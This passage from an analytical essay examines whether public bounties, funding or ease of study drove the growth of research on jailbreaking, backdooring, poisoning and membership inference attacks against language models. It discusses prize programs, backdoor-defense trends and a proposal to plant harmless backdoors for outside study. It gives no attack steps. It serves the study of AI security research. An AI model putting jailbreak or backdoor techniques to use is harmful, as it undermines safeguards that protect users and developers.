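| What happened to topics that were easy but had no bounties? | They stayed small | They grew too | Favors ease, on thin evidence |
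| Did poorer universities choose jailbreaks more often? | Only if sponsors favored them | Yes | Not tested by the studies above |

The strongest argument that public prizes didn't start the boom in language model security research is that it was already under way when they were introduced. This research was growing fast in 2023, the year before Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks and Gray Swan's Arena opened. Researchers had also written most of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count for 2024 before either program began, though these counts include much besides jailbreaks.

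Other kinds of money are harder to date. Some of the 2019 safety papers in the conference tracker were already linked to a safety organization or funder, so some support existed well before ChatGPT. Developers could also have already been hiring people who broke models when they first offered prizes to the public. Students might have expected such jobs before anyone advertised them, and a record of job notices wouldn't show that. Since 2024, money and interest have grown together, so timing is much less useful for explaining the later part of the boom.

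The evidence about researchers without funding is only indirect. The tracker's full-text search found no link to a safety organization or funder in about three-quarters of the safety papers, although universities, companies or ordinary government grants may have paid for them. A more direct test would compare the share of jailbreak papers among funded and unfunded researchers. But a higher share among the funded wouldn't prove that money changed their topic, because a funder interested in jailbreaks will pick people who already study them. The comparison would need to follow the same people from before they received the money.

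Backdoors are the best available example of a topic that was funded but hard. The number of papers on defenses against them more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, after IARPA had announced its detection program, as we would expect if money moved the field. But researchers tested most of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed on small, simple images, which are easy to work with. Sponsors may have helped make the topic popular, while convenience may have determined which version of it people studied. This is a guess, because the review doesn't show who paid for the papers.

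Membership inference, or working out whether a text was in a model's training data, is the opposite case. Zhang mentions a surge in these attacks, even though none of the developers' bounties described earlier paid for them. Rando and colleagues marked the topic with fewer difficulties than any other area they compared, so if ease drives research, it should have grown. However, the evidence for a surge is one review's impression, not a yearly count, and lawsuits over training data may also have drawn researchers to the topic.

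If the ease of automatic scoring shaped the field, researchers would neglect jailbreaks that are hard to automate. The ICML workshop speaker's complaint about neglected conversational attacks fits this prediction. A better test would be whether the number of jailbreak papers rose after the release of shared benchmarks such as JailbreakBench, and whether it rose most for the kinds of request in those benchmarks.

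Changes that affect only money or only ease would be more informative than further counts. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for biology jailbreaks. If the number of qualified applicants rose soon afterward, with no change in the model or in who could use it, that would suggest the money mattered. OpenAI would have to release the figures, because its nondisclosure agreements keep most of the resulting work out of the literature. The effect of ease could be tested if developers planted harmless backdoors in their own large models, as has been proposed, and let outsiders study those models. Research on realistic poisoning would become much easier without anyone offering a prize for it. If many more academics then took up the topic, that would suggest the difficulty of the research had been keeping them out.
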